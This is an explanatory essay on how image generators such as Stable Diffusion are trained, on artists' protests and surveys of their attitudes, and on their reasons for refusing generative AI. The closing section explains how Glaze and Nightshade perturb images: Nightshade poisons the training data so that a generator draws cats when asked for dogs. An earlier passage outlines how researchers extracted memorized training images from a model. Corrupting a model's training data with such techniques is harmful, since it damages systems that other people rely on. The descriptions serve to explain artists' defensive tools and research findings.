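# How Artists and Designers Have Responded to Generative AI, and the Ethics of Machine-Made Creative Work

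## How image generators are built and how the dispute began

Generative AI is software that produces new pictures, text or other media after learning patterns from many existing examples. Image generators make pictures, usually from a written description called a prompt. The best-known early ones, DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, reached the public in 2022, and within months illustrators, concept artists and designers were arguing about them. Some refuse to use generative AI and often try to keep it out of their workplaces and communities. Others would accept it if companies asked artists for permission to train on their work, credited them and paid them. Still others treat it as one more tool and judge it by what a person makes with it.

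Much of the dispute is about what happens to an artist's picture inside the software. Stable Diffusion is the easiest generator to understand, because both the model and the list of its training images are public.

### Collecting the pictures

Image generators learn from training data, which consists of pictures and their captions. Stable Diffusion's came from LAION-5B, a collection that the non-profit group LAION released in 2022. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe extracting image links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept links that came with alt-text, the short description that a web author attaches to a picture so that screen-reading programs can read it aloud. Collecting material from websites automatically, usually without asking the people who made it, is called scraping. They began with about 50 billion pictures and used CLIP,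 an OpenAI program that scores how well a picture fits a piece of text, to remove the poor matches. That left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

LAION-5B is a list of links to pictures, with a caption and a few measurements for each, so anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures from the sites that host them. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Glaze* that the filter took no account of copyright. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the collection for academic research only, but companies built commercial products on Stable Diffusion, which was trained on part of it. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Opt-In Art* that more than 191 million pictures, a third of one subset used to train Stable Diffusion, contained artwork. LAION-5B later went offline for a time after researchers reported child sexual abuse material in it.

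### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a program that removes noise from pictures. Noise is random speckle, like the static on an untuned television.

Training starts by shrinking the pictures. In the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, a network called an encoder compresses each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers and drops detail too fine for the eye to notice. A matching decoder can turn the grid back into a picture. The software then picks a noise level at random and mixes that much noise into the grid. Leaving the compression aside, the mixture is

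x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where x is the picture, ε is the noise and a is a number between 1 and 0 that sets the balance. With a near 1 the picture is almost clean; with a near 0 hardly any of it survives. The model receives x′ along with the caption, which a separate text network has turned into numbers, and it outputs a guess at ε. The software compares the guess with the noise that it really added, squares the difference, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that training can change, 890 million of them in Stable Diffusion) to make that difference smaller. Then it moves on to other pictures, and repeats this a vast number of times.

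A model trained to remove noise can generate pictures because a good guess at the noise on a half-ruined picture of a dog depends on regularities in how dogs look. The caption narrows down which regularities apply. A model that guesses well for millions of captioned pictures has therefore learned many links between words and shapes, colours and textures.

To make a new picture, the user supplies only a prompt. The software fills a grid with random noise and runs the model on it as though a picture lay underneath. It removes part of the noise that the model predicts, runs the model again on what remains, and repeats this for 25 to 1,000 steps. The decoder then expands the result to full size. The picture comes from the prompt, the starting noise and the regularities the model has learned, so the same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise changes.

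### What the model keeps from one picture

The finished model does not store its training images as a folder of pictures, and it is too small to hold them all. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, put Stable Diffusion's training set at 160 million images. That allows between five and six parameters per image, while a picture 512 pixels square contains 786,432 colour values. Ren and colleagues count 600 million training images, which would allow fewer than two parameters per image. A typical picture leaves behind minute adjustments to the parameters, mixed in with the adjustments from all the others.

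Nasr and colleagues, however, tested whether a model had memorized particular training images. They took the captions of the 350,000 pictures that recurred most often in the training data and generated 500 images from each. Each image started from different random noise, so a prompt that kept producing the same image suggested that the model had memorized something. Among the 175 million generated images, they found a little over a hundred near-copies of training pictures. More than half were photographs of people, and the rest were mostly products, logos, posters and other graphics. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data.

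The search deliberately favoured duplicated pictures, so the result can't be used to estimate how often the model reproduces an ordinary one. The team also tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures and recovered none. Imagen, a larger Google model, did worse, reproducing 23 of the 1,000 most-repeated pictures and 3 of 500 unusual ones that had occurred only once. An illustrator whose drawing is on a single web page therefore has little reason to expect a near-copy from Stable Diffusion, but less assurance about bigger models. An image that thousands of sites have reposted is at much greater risk of being copied.

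Nasr and colleagues counted a generated image as a copy only if it matched a single training image. They did not count an instantly recognisable generated portrait of Barack Obama, because it matched no one photograph in the training data. Many artists' complaints concern similar images, which resemble a body of work without matching any one piece.

### How style imitation works

Style imitation means making new pictures that look like a particular artist's work without copying any single piece. The quick method is to put the artist's name in the prompt. Shan and colleagues give the example of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski, many of whose pictures were in the training data with his name in the captions. Adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt steers each step of noise removal towards what those pictures have in common.

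The method works only if the artist is fairly well known. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how well known. They ranked two sets of 400 art styles by the number of matching pictures in the training data, generated 1,000 images in each style with three older versions of Stable Diffusion, and scored how closely the results resembled the originals. Resemblance jumped at 112 to 241 pictures, depending on the version and the set of styles. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the team inferred them from finished models instead of training new ones with more or fewer pictures of the same artist. The inference also assumes that every picture influences the model equally, which the team doubted.

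A generator can learn to imitate artists below that threshold through extra training, called fine-tuning. Someone takes a finished generator and continues the noise-removal exercise on a small batch of one artist's pictures, captioned with the artist's name or an invented word, until that word produces the artist's style. Shan and colleagues found that this took about 20 works and some 18 minutes on an old consumer graphics card. *DreamBooth* (2022) needs only three to five pictures to teach a generator one particular subject, such as somebody's pet. In an early case, a Reddit user fine-tuned a generator to imitate the American artist Hollie Mengert and shared it for anyone to download. When Shan and colleagues showed artists original works by 23 artists beside machine imitations, 77 per cent of the respondents rated the imitations successful or very successful. Some said they could spot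 differences up close but doubted the public would.

Extra training can also lead a model to produce copies of its training images. According to research reviewed in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), this memorization gets stronger as the add-on that stores the new training gets larger.

Ren and colleagues asked whether a generator needs any art in its original training to imitate an artist's style. They trained one from scratch on 9 million photographs, after filtering out nearly all paintings, drawings and illustrations, and then trained it further on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. Judging style alone, viewers preferred its imitations to those of Stable Diffusion with the artist's name in the prompt 76 per cent of the time. They preferred it in only 31.5 per cent of comparisons with a stronger imitation technique running on Stable Diffusion,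 so a large stock of art in the original training seems to help. The experiment still suggests that a company could build a usable art generator from work whose makers have opted in. It also suggests that keeping an artist's work out of the original training data does little to protect the style, since anyone with a couple of dozen of the artist's pictures can add it later.

### Whole pictures and parts of pictures

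The same models can also edit existing pictures. In inpainting, which Rombach and colleagues tested, the user marks an area and the model fills only that area, matching it to its surroundings. Adobe's Photoshop offers such a function, called Generative Fill. A designer can select a lamp post, type what should replace it, and keep the rest of the image as it was. Other functions extend a photograph's background past its edge or enlarge and sharpen a small image.

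Filling in a background is typically an assistive use, in which AI does part of a job while a person makes the main creative decisions. Generating a whole picture is more often a substitutive use, in which AI produces work that someone would otherwise have hired a person to make. But an illustrator can generate a whole picture as a throwaway reference for a drawing, and a company can use a fill function to replace its retoucher.

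### How the dispute began

In August 2022 Jason Allen won first place in a digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. He had generated much of the picture with Midjourney and then touched it up. According to *AI Art is Theft* (2024), a philosophical study of the artists' protests, it is unclear whether the judges understood what Midjourney was, and the early argument was about cheating. Allen told an interviewer, "Art is dead, dude. It's over. AI won. Humans lost." He later sought a copyright in the picture.

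That autumn, AI-generated images began to arrive in bulk on the sites where artists show their work. NovelAI, a subscription service, launched a generator for anime-style art on 3 October. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) reports that by November about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv, the largest platform for such art, were AI-generated. The share among comics was only 4 per cent, probably because generators of the time could not keep characters looking the same from panel to panel. Also in November, the art site DeviantArt launched its own generator and put members' work into the training pool by default, which angered many of them.

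In December the anger reached ArtStation, a portfolio site that matters a great deal to people looking for work in games and film. AI images had begun to appear on its front page. Creative Bloq's *Wow, the ArtStation homepage is getting seriously trolled right now* quotes an artist who enjoyed using Midjourney but called it "beyond disrespectful" to put prompted images beside work that took hundreds of hours. Members then filled their portfolios with a protest image by Alexander Nanitchkov, a crossed-out "AI" sign. According to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*, they uploaded it thousands of times within a week, and it came to dominate the site's trending page. Epic Games, ArtStation's owner, replied that its guidelines did not prohibit AI tools, according to PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI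 art*. ArtStation eventually banned the protest images.

In January 2023 a group of artists, including the concept artist Karla Ortiz, brought a class action in California against Stability AI (the company behind Stable Diffusion), Midjourney and DeviantArt. One of their central arguments was that the generators work by a kind of collage. This is ordinarily wrong, because the model has no stored pictures to cut up, but the near-copies that Nasr and colleagues recovered give the argument some support in rare cases.

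The dispute reached a much wider audience on 25 March 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT and users began turning family photographs and famous memes into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a Ghibli-style portrait on social media. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised a "conservative approach" to the styles of individual artists and had built in a refusal for some requests, but people could still imitate a whole studio. Megumi Ishitani, a director of the anime series *One Piece*, called the images unauthorized and said that they cheapened Ghibli. The studio had not officially responded by April.

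Many people responded to the craze for Studio Ghibli-style images by quoting Miyazaki's words "utterly disgusted" and "an insult to life itself". *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) reports that he was responding to a demonstration of AI animation in 2016. The remarks are good evidence of his temper but weaker evidence of his view of ChatGPT's image generator, which did not yet exist.

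OpenAI's current generator, described in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), can keep a character or product consistent through repeated edits, animate it as a GIF, and produce a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone.

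## What artists and designers say about generative AI

Artists filled ArtStation with protest images in December 2022, but this didn't show how many other artists agreed with them. Surveys should be a better measure, but their results differ widely. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed professional artists and found that 99 per cent disliked generative AI. A few months later, Adobe surveyed people in creative work and classed only 10 per cent as sceptics. Both results may be accurate for the people who answered.

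### Refusal and pressure at work

For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 people between October 2025 and January 2026. Anyone who identified as a professional visual artist or had earned any income from visual art could take part, and respondents included illustrators, graphic designers, videographers and tattoo artists. About three quarters made their living mainly from art. The team found 343 of the respondents online and asked them for evidence of their work, such as a portfolio, so impostors are unlikely to have distorted the answers much.

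Of these artists, 92 per cent strongly disliked generative AI. Some 85 per cent never used it in their work, even for text, and 88 per cent never used image generators. Even so, 45 per cent came across AI-generated pictures in their work every day.

Four in five respondents believed they were competing with generative AI, 90 per cent said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 75 per cent said it had made their jobs or client base less secure. Fewer, 54 per cent, said it had reduced their income, while 43 per cent gave a neutral answer. The difference matters because artists can check their income against last year's accounts, but to assess their opportunities they have to judge the whole market. A third (33 per cent) said clients or employers now expected work sooner, and 65 per cent had noticed no change.

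Some artists who refuse to use generative AI had tried it first. One illustrator and designer tested Midjourney and a similar service, then stopped after learning that the companies were "sourcing their art without permission of the artist". Another gave up because the tools never produced anything usable. Avoiding generative AI also takes some effort, because software companies keep adding generators to programs that artists already own. A graphic designer had stopped updating Photoshop and kept switching off new features. An illustrator had stopped using Adobe's products entirely because of fears that clients' work would end up in training data.

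Reputation is another reason to avoid generative AI. A scientific illustrator and concept artist wrote that "being caught with AI art is a death sentence" for an illustrator in any serious field, because art directors would blacklist the offender. In such a market, even an artist with no moral objection would have good reason to stay away from generators, so the 85 per cent who never use them may not all be abstaining on moral grounds. Almost everyone in this sample also disliked the technology, though.

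About a third of respondents said that their clients or employers encouraged AI, a third that they discouraged it, and a third neither. Some who answered "neither" had clients with differing views, such as an illustrator whose publishing clients prohibited AI while the advertising clients were much more relaxed about it. Encouragement came mostly from employers, and discouragement mostly from freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, quality and their own reputations. One respondent's former boss had said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai", although every department that tried it had found it much worse than people at some tasks. An animator described AI use as "highly encouraged to the point that it feels mandatory". Artists who don't use AI generators may still have to work from their output, as when a client sends a 3D artist an AI-generated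 image to build on. Overall, 57 per cent of respondents felt that they had lost bargaining power.

Artists who refuse to use AI also have to convince other people that they don't use it. After seeing colleagues falsely accused of using AI, one wrote, "I now record the creation process of most things". Another described the "pressure and anxiety in proving you are a real person now". But about 17 per cent were positive about the future of their careers, including an illustrator and printmaker who said that the spread of AI pictures had "just brought me more customers" who wanted handmade things.

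### The undecided middle

Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) reports very different attitudes. The survey covered nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Adobe sorted them by their attitudes to AI and their use of it into "AI Champions" (25 per cent), "Enthusiastic Converts" (24 per cent), "Deliberate Skeptics" (10 per cent) and a "pragmatic middle" (41 per cent). Adobe sells Photoshop and the Firefly image generator, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Its staff designed the questions, although an outside firm did the fieldwork.

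Most people in the pragmatic middle use AI at least weekly, and a quarter use it daily. About half describe themselves as mostly open to it but not convinced, and 27 per cent are excited. Adobe, which sells AI tools, calls them "still reachable".

Adobe's profiles of the four groups show that its figure "86% say AI has been positive for their work overall" covers only the pragmatic middle. Because the company lists it directly after the 41 per cent, readers could mistake it for the view of everyone surveyed. Among the converts, 90 per cent called AI positive for their work, while 78 per cent of the champions called it *very* positive and 56 per cent of the sceptics called it negative. Together, these figures put the share of the whole sample that called AI positive between about 76 and 86 per cent, so the misreading exaggerates it by ten points at most. A companion study, Adobe's *The Future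 of Creative Work*, found that 84.8 per cent of US creative professionals felt positively about AI. Another Adobe survey, reported in Digital Camera World's *The AIs have it!* (2025), also gave a figure of 86 per cent, but for the share of creators who used generative AI.

Fewer professionals are excited about AI than feel positive about it at work. In the US, 50 per cent said they were excited, compared with 36 per cent in the UK and 30 per cent in Japan. Among American professionals, 39 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 were excited, compared with 54 per cent of those aged 25 to 34. Young people who resisted AI mentioned theft from other artists, and several said they wanted to learn by making their own mistakes.

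Artists who approve of the tools can also disapprove of how companies make them. In the pragmatic middle, 92 per cent believed AI should not be trained on artists' work without consent. Among the converts, 68 per cent were concerned about copyright.

### Seeing a threat and a benefit at once

A study that predates Adobe's found the same combination of views. For *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024) surveyed artists between March and September 2023, when image generators had been in public use for about a year. They recruited roughly half of their respondents through social media, flyers, emails to artists' groups and personal contacts, and the rest through a commercial survey panel. Of the 459 people who gave complete answers, 62 per cent agreed that AI models were a threat to art workers, 45 per cent agreed that AI art models were a positive development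 in the field of art, and 22 per cent agreed with both.

The largest majority, 80 per cent, wanted companies to be required to disclose in detail which pictures they had trained on. Views on payment were much more divided. The most common answer, at 23 per cent, was to want no payment but not want for-profit companies to profit from their art. Another 18 per cent were willing to donate their work to train AI.

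*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reports figures for 252 artists that appear in more recent discussion, but they come from the same 2023 answers. The paper kept only respondents who lived in the United States and were practising artists. Of these, 60.6 per cent saw a threat, 46 per cent a positive development, and 21.8 per cent both. These results closely match the originals, but they are not independent confirmation because they reuse the same data. The 252 included 108 painters and 49 photographers but only 19 designers and 6 illustrators, the two occupations at the centre of the present dispute.

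Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein found that 104 of the 252 respondents saw AI purely as a threat or purely as a benefit. The other 148 saw it as both, were neutral on at least one question, or agreed with neither statement. Artists who had used AI to make art were nearly three times as likely to see it as both (29.7 per cent) as those who had not (10.9 per cent).

### How attitudes change

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, surveyed and interviewed the same Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. Unlike a single survey, this can show whether people who object to AI go on objecting. The study began with 17 painters, 11 of them professionals in games, publishing or design and 6 of them hobbyists. The researchers recruited them before the well-known image generators reached the public, so anger about those generators can't have influenced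 who volunteered.

Each year the painters rated how positive they were about using generative AI in creative work, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average fell from 2.18 in 2021 to 1.20 in 2022, when AI images were spreading across Chinese art forums and the painters called them garbage and "worthless collages". It rose to 5.07 in 2023 and 8.07 in 2024, then fell slightly to 7.57 in 2025. From 2021 to 2025, their agreement that the copyright and authorship of AI-made work needed clarifying rose from 7.82 to 9.57.

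The interviews suggest several reasons for the rise. AI images got better, and painters who had mocked them began saving them as references. Colleagues posted AI drafts in group chats, and clients began to ask why a concept sketch had been done without AI. "Even if I don't like AI art, I have no choice," one painter said in 2024. By 2025, five participants reported shrinking pay, fewer openings or unemployment. One had gone from one game concept drawing a week to three a day for almost the same salary. Artists who rate AI highly for creative work are evidently not always better off because of it.

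The professionals ended up more favourable than the hobbyists, at close to 8 against about 6, although that comparison includes only eight people. The averages also need some caution. Meng and colleagues report 13 participants in each of the last two years, but 13 whole-number answers cannot average 8.07 or 7.57, whereas 14 can. They also quote a 2025 remark from a painter whom their table lists as having left after 2022. The change is large enough that errors of this size would not reverse its direction. It may not hold outside China, since Meng and colleagues warn that the country's industrialized illustration business may have pushed painters towards AI unusually quickly.

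### Who answers

The gap between the Carnegie Mellon and Adobe findings is probably due more to how researchers found their respondents than to anything else, but settling this would require asking both samples the same questions.

Jiang, a professional illustrator and researcher, asked artists in a personal network to share the survey's entry form on Bluesky, Twitter, Tumblr, Discord and Instagram. Forms shared among friends tend to reach people who already agree with one another. The team did not pay respondents and described the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which gave artists with a grievance more reason to take part. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may have over-represented strong and negative views, and they do not claim to speak for all professional visual artists.

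The sample was also unusual in that about two thirds identified as LGBTQ+, 19 per cent as transgender and 25 per cent as disabled. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, reports that transgender, non-binary and disabled people in the United States tend to view AI much more negatively than members of dominant social groups. To attract both supporters and critics, the study's recruiting material asked for attitudes "positive or negative", but the typical volunteer disliked generative AI and never used it. Neutral wording in an invitation may therefore do little to balance a sample.

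Adobe's selection skewed the other way, because its survey excluded anyone who was "not at all familiar" with AI. Adobe does not explain how it found the remaining respondents or say when it surveyed them. For an earlier survey of 2,002 people, Adobe (2024) used an opt-in, non-probability sample, meaning that respondents had volunteered to take surveys and were not drawn at random from the profession. If the 2026 survey used the same method, it would have missed artists who avoid such surveys. The choice of population also matters. Adobe's *87 Percent of Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026) covered more than 16,000 "creators", a much looser category than professional artists, and 75 per cent of them called creative AI integrated or essential to how they worked.

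A similar contrast appeared in 2023. Shan and colleagues asked a handful of professional artists to circulate a questionnaire in their own community groups, and 78 per cent of those who answered expected AI imitation to affect their job security. Lovato and colleagues, who took half their sample from a commercial panel, found that 62 per cent saw AI as a threat to art workers. The surveys also asked different questions, so the 16-point gap can't be attributed entirely to recruitment.

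### Occupation and employment

Illustrators are more wary of AI than graphic designers, even within a single survey. In Adobe's American figures, 25 per cent of illustrators were sceptical of AI or against it, compared with 13 per cent of graphic designers. Among illustrators, 42 per cent were excited about it, compared with 54 per cent of graphic designers. This difference between occupations is small compared with the gap between the surveys. Even if everyone in the Carnegie Mellon sample were an illustrator, we would expect about a quarter of them to be hostile based on Adobe's figures, but 99 per cent were.

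Earning a living from art does not explain the gap either, since professionals seem, if anything, to view AI somewhat more favourably. In the appendix to Lovato and colleagues' survey, 59 per cent of self-described professionals saw a threat, against 66 per cent of the others, and 48 per cent called AI art a positive development, against 43 per cent. The Chinese professionals were also more favourable than the hobbyists, and in Adobe's survey the creators who made money from their work were more excited than creators in general.

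Whether someone is freelance or salaried may matter more. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, freelancers could sometimes choose clients who disliked AI, while employees had managers who wanted them to use it. A salaried designer may therefore use AI every week without having chosen to. Adobe reports weekly and daily use but doesn't separate willing users from reluctant ones. It breaks down its results by role, age, experience and country, but doesn't compare freelancers with employees. Interface designers are largely missing from this evidence. Adobe's four roles are graphic design, illustration, photography and video, though Jiang and colleagues quote one interface designer who had worked at a large corporation that pushed AI heavily.

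Artists who have used AI tend to view it more favourably. Among Lovato and colleagues' respondents, 64 per cent of those who had used AI to make art called it a positive development, compared with 27 per cent of those who had not. If that sample had contained as few users as the Carnegie Mellon one, about 33 per cent would still have called it positive. This calculation is crude, because having once made an AI picture differs from using AI at work, but it suggests that a lack of first-hand use explains only part of the hostility Jiang and colleagues recorded. Opinion also affects use, since people who dislike a tool seldom take it up.

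### What the questions ask

Small changes in a question can produce very different percentages. Adobe reports that 92 per cent of its pragmatic middle believed AI should not be trained on artists' work without consent. Elsewhere it counts only people who *strongly* agreed, and reports 40 per cent of graphic designers and 48 per cent of illustrators.

The word "AI" also covers different kinds of tools. In *ORIBA* (2025), a study of a chatbot for artists who invent their own characters, participants rated text-based AI 4.07 on average and image generation 3.07, and they disagreed much more about image generation. Adobe's questions are mostly about "AI" in general, so an illustrator who plans projects with a chatbot but would never generate a picture could truthfully report using AI regularly. Jiang and colleagues asked about generative AI and then separately about image generators.

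People can also avoid generative AI for reasons unrelated to their opinion of it. In The Open University's *To Design or to DesAIgn?*, 80 per cent of design students rarely or never used AI-generated images on their courses, but around half assumed that the university did not permit it. High software costs and uncertainty about intellectual property also put people off. While 85 per cent thought that skill with AI images would improve their job prospects, only about half wanted it formally included in their courses. The survey is part of a project that began in 2024, according to McKenna and Scott's *Adventures in Copilot whispering*. Only 80 of the more than 1,000 students invited replied (7.5 per cent), and many were older students who had already had careers, so the percentages are a weak guide to design students in general.

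The table sets the questions beside the answers they drew.

| Survey | How people came to answer | What the question measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, 2025–26 | Artists' networks, social media, a convention | Liking or disliking generative AI | 99% dislike |
| Adobe, published 2026 | Method not stated; people unfamiliar with AI excluded | Excitement about AI in creative work | 50% of US professionals excited |
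| Lovato and colleagues, 2023 | Half through artists' networks and publicity, half from a panel | Whether AI art models are a positive development for art | 45% agree |
| Meng and colleagues, 2021–25 | Open calls on Chinese social media in 2021 | Positive attitude to applying AI to creative work, 0 to 10 | 1.20 in 2022, 7.57 in 2025 |
| The Open University, 2024 | Invitation to all students on design modules | Whether AI image skills help a career | 85% agree |

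Someone could dislike generative AI and think it bad for art, yet find it useful at work and expect to need it for the next job. That person would be counted as hostile in the Carnegie Mellon survey and as favourable in the Open University one.

### "Most artists" and "most designers"

None of these surveys gives a reliable percentage for artists or designers as a whole, because none selected its respondents at random. If Jiang and colleagues had drawn their 378 people at random from a complete list of professional artists, their figures would have been accurate to within about five percentage points. No such list exists for an occupation with so many freelancers and part-timers. Without random selection, the usual margin of error doesn't apply, however many people answer, so Adobe's survey of 16,000 creators has the same limitation as the Open University's survey of 80 students.

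Dislike of generative AI is nearly universal among the working artists Jiang and colleagues reached, most of them in North America and Europe, and it extends to refusing to use AI in their daily work. This shows that the opposition includes many people who live by their art, but not that most illustrators, let alone most designers, refuse AI. Adobe's survey is good evidence that many professionals, especially graphic designers, use AI regularly and think it helps their work. Its finding that sceptics make up only a tenth of the field is unreliable, because the people most determined to avoid AI are probably the least likely to be in the sample.

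Respondents across the surveys come closest to agreement on how models should be trained. In Lovato and colleagues' mixed sample, 80 per cent supported disclosure of training data. In Adobe's survey, 92 per cent of the undecided group and 97 per cent of the sceptics supported consent. Agreement across such different samples is more persuasive than any one figure. Adobe's result suits its business, since the company advertises Firefly as trained only on content it has permission to use. But Lovato and colleagues had no such product to sell, and the Chinese painters rated copyright as increasingly important even as they grew more favourable to the tools.

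## The case for refusing generative AI

The surveys measure how many artists avoid generative AI, but short answers leave little room for reasons. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* describes those reasons more fully. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 15 queer artists living in the United States for about an hour each between March and May 2024. They recruited the artists through a form shared on Reddit and Twitter. The group included illustrators, fan artists, a game developer, a potter and several writers, and those who gave their age were between 20 and 33.

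Eight of the 15 interviewees never used generative AI, six used it rarely and one sometimes. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. Because so many critics came forward, the researchers focused on why people distrust or avoid the technology. The interviews therefore can't show how common refusal is. The researchers also interpreted the answers through the work of José Esteban Muñoz, a theorist who saw queer art as a shared activity opposed to capitalism, so another team might have put less weight on community.

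Some of the artists' reasons for refusing would no longer apply if a company trained a generator only on work that people had agreed to supply. Permission alone would not resolve their other objections, which concern what art is for and who gets paid to make it.

### Art between people

Few interviewees saw art mainly as a way to produce pictures. One man crochets presents for his friends, partly because he thinks American men seldom learn to show appreciation for one another. Another artist gives friends pottery as a reminder of their love. A third realized she was queer through fan fiction and fan art. One fan artist said, "We need to value people around us more than we value products." On this view, a drawing matters partly because somebody spent time on it with other people in mind, and a generator takes that away even when the picture looks just as good.

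The study gives an example from late 2023, when somebody posted a version of Keith Haring's *Unfinished Painting* that they had completed with AI. Haring, who died of AIDS, had left the picture incomplete to represent how the disease interrupts lives. Filling in the rest erased that meaning.

The children's illustrator Rob Biddulph has a similar complaint about the AI posters he sees in shops and cafes. In TechRadar's *I don't think this is a fight that artists can afford to* (2026), he describes "a sort of soullessness" in them and finds it sad that people settle for it. He objects to their lack of personality, not their quality, so better generators would not necessarily satisfy him.

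Making things also matters to the people who make them. The game developer in the interviews spoke of the "inherent joy" of solving a problem on your own. An artist interviewed by Future Women feared that relying on AI would cut the "tether" between artists and their practice.

This is a stronger reason to keep drawing than to want other people to stop using generators. The refusers don't reject machines in general. An embroiderer in the study saw hand and machine embroidery as two approaches to the same art, and thought the difference with AI was that people tried to pass it off as something else. Honest labelling would deal with that complaint. People can also work hard with a generator. Johnny Sheridan, whose AI images caused a row in Belfast in 2026, said they took "far more than pressing a button". The photographer who wrote Digital Camera World's *It took far more than pressing a button*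 agreed with him, despite wanting generative AI to disappear.

### Tracing and opt-outs

Many artists regard training on their work without permission as theft. Fan artists reach a similar conclusion from their communities' older rule against tracing, which means copying another fan artist's drawing directly without permission or credit. But artists also publish "bases", template figures meant for others to draw over. One interviewee compared a generator trained on scraped art to tracing and one trained on volunteered art to using a base.

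The rule against tracing protects the drawing that a fellow artist has done. Fan artists draw characters that belong to studios and publishers, often without asking, which a critic could call a double standard, but a fan who draws a famous character from scratch has still done the drawing. Anyone who objects to AI only because it uses artists' drawings without permission should be willing to use a generator trained on volunteered work.

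Artists would still have to trust a company to honor an opt-out. The potter worried about Microsoft taking pictures from a forgotten 2013 Tumblr blog, and doubted that a company would honor an opt-out even if it offered one. The fear is reasonable, as Tumblr and Reddit have both since decided to sell their users' data to AI developers. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to check whether a company has honored an opt-out. Opting out also doesn't undo what a finished model has already learned from the pictures.

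One fan artist thought real consent would make generators "a lot more ethical" but still worried that people would use them to make sexual or derogatory pictures that the contributing artists would never have wanted.

### Solidarity

Only one of the 15 interviewees made a living mainly from art, but many worried about those who do. One illustrator called her avoidance of generative AI "deliberate" because companies had trained it on people's work without consent. She was most concerned about its use at the expense of working artists, writers and actors. Another artist felt guilty after once asking ChatGPT to explain a technical idea. She called it "almost a type of betrayal to my values" because the company had trained the model without consent and AI art had taken jobs.

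A generator trained on licensed pictures could still take an illustrator's commissions, so licensing would not remove this objection. The objection depends on generators taking work, and it doesn't justify avoiding every use. Several interviewees were more relaxed about private or non-profit uses than commercial ones. One writer would never use AI to write her stories but had used it for research and for editing pitch letters. Another interviewee wanted artists to argue less about whether anyone should use AI and more about workers' rights in creative industries.

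### Energy and water

Artists and designers often cite environmental impact. In Creative Boom's *Should you be publicly anti-AI?*, an anonymous freelance designer gave it as one of three reasons for discomfort. The artist who spoke of a tether was also concerned about water, though neither gave a figure.

*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2024) measured the electricity that a range of openly available models used. Image generators averaged about 2.9 watt-hours per picture, and the least efficient used about 11.5. A computer that draws 100 watts uses 800 watt-hours in an eight-hour day, enough to generate about 275 pictures at the average rate. An artist who paints digitally all day may therefore use more electricity than a colleague who generates a few dozen images.

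The environmental argument is weak against a single image but stronger against a service that encourages people to make billions of them. If the 4 billion images that people make each week with OpenAI's tools each took 2.9 watt-hours, they would use about 600 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 57,000 American homes. The real figure could be well above or below that, because OpenAI's models and hardware differ from the ones in the test, and the estimate leaves out training.

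### Withholding and protecting pictures

Refusal often goes beyond image generators, and some artists have also given up Adobe's programs. One potter has stopped putting art online and shows it only in person. That is probably the most reliable way to keep new work out of training data, but it also hides the work from almost everyone who might like or buy it. Fan fiction writers put "do not scrape" notices above their stories, though the interviewee who described the notices doubted they would stop anyone.

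Artists who want to keep showing their work can first treat it with Glaze or Nightshade, two free programs from the University of Chicago. Both programs change a picture's colours slightly. People barely notice the changes, but they alter the grid of numbers an encoder produces from the picture.

Glaze is a program meant to prevent image generators from imitating an artist's style. It makes a copy of the artwork in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's, and uses an encoder to turn both versions into grids of numbers. It then searches for small changes to the original that move its grid closer to the copy's while keeping the visible difference below a set limit. A generator fine-tuned on the treated pictures learns the wrong style. In tests by Shan and colleagues, who developed Glaze, artists judged the protection successful more than 92 per cent of the time under ordinary conditions.

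Nightshade is meant to damage the generator. It can alter a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog but the encoder produces numbers more like those for a cat. If a company scrapes enough of these pictures, captioned "dog," and trains a generator on them, the generator draws cats when someone asks for dogs. Nightshade's developers corrupted a single prompt in a version of Stable Diffusion with fewer than 100 treated pictures. So few can work because training sets, though huge, contain far fewer pictures of any one thing. One of the queer artists liked the idea for a different reason, hoping that spoiled training data would make generators produce stranger pictures.

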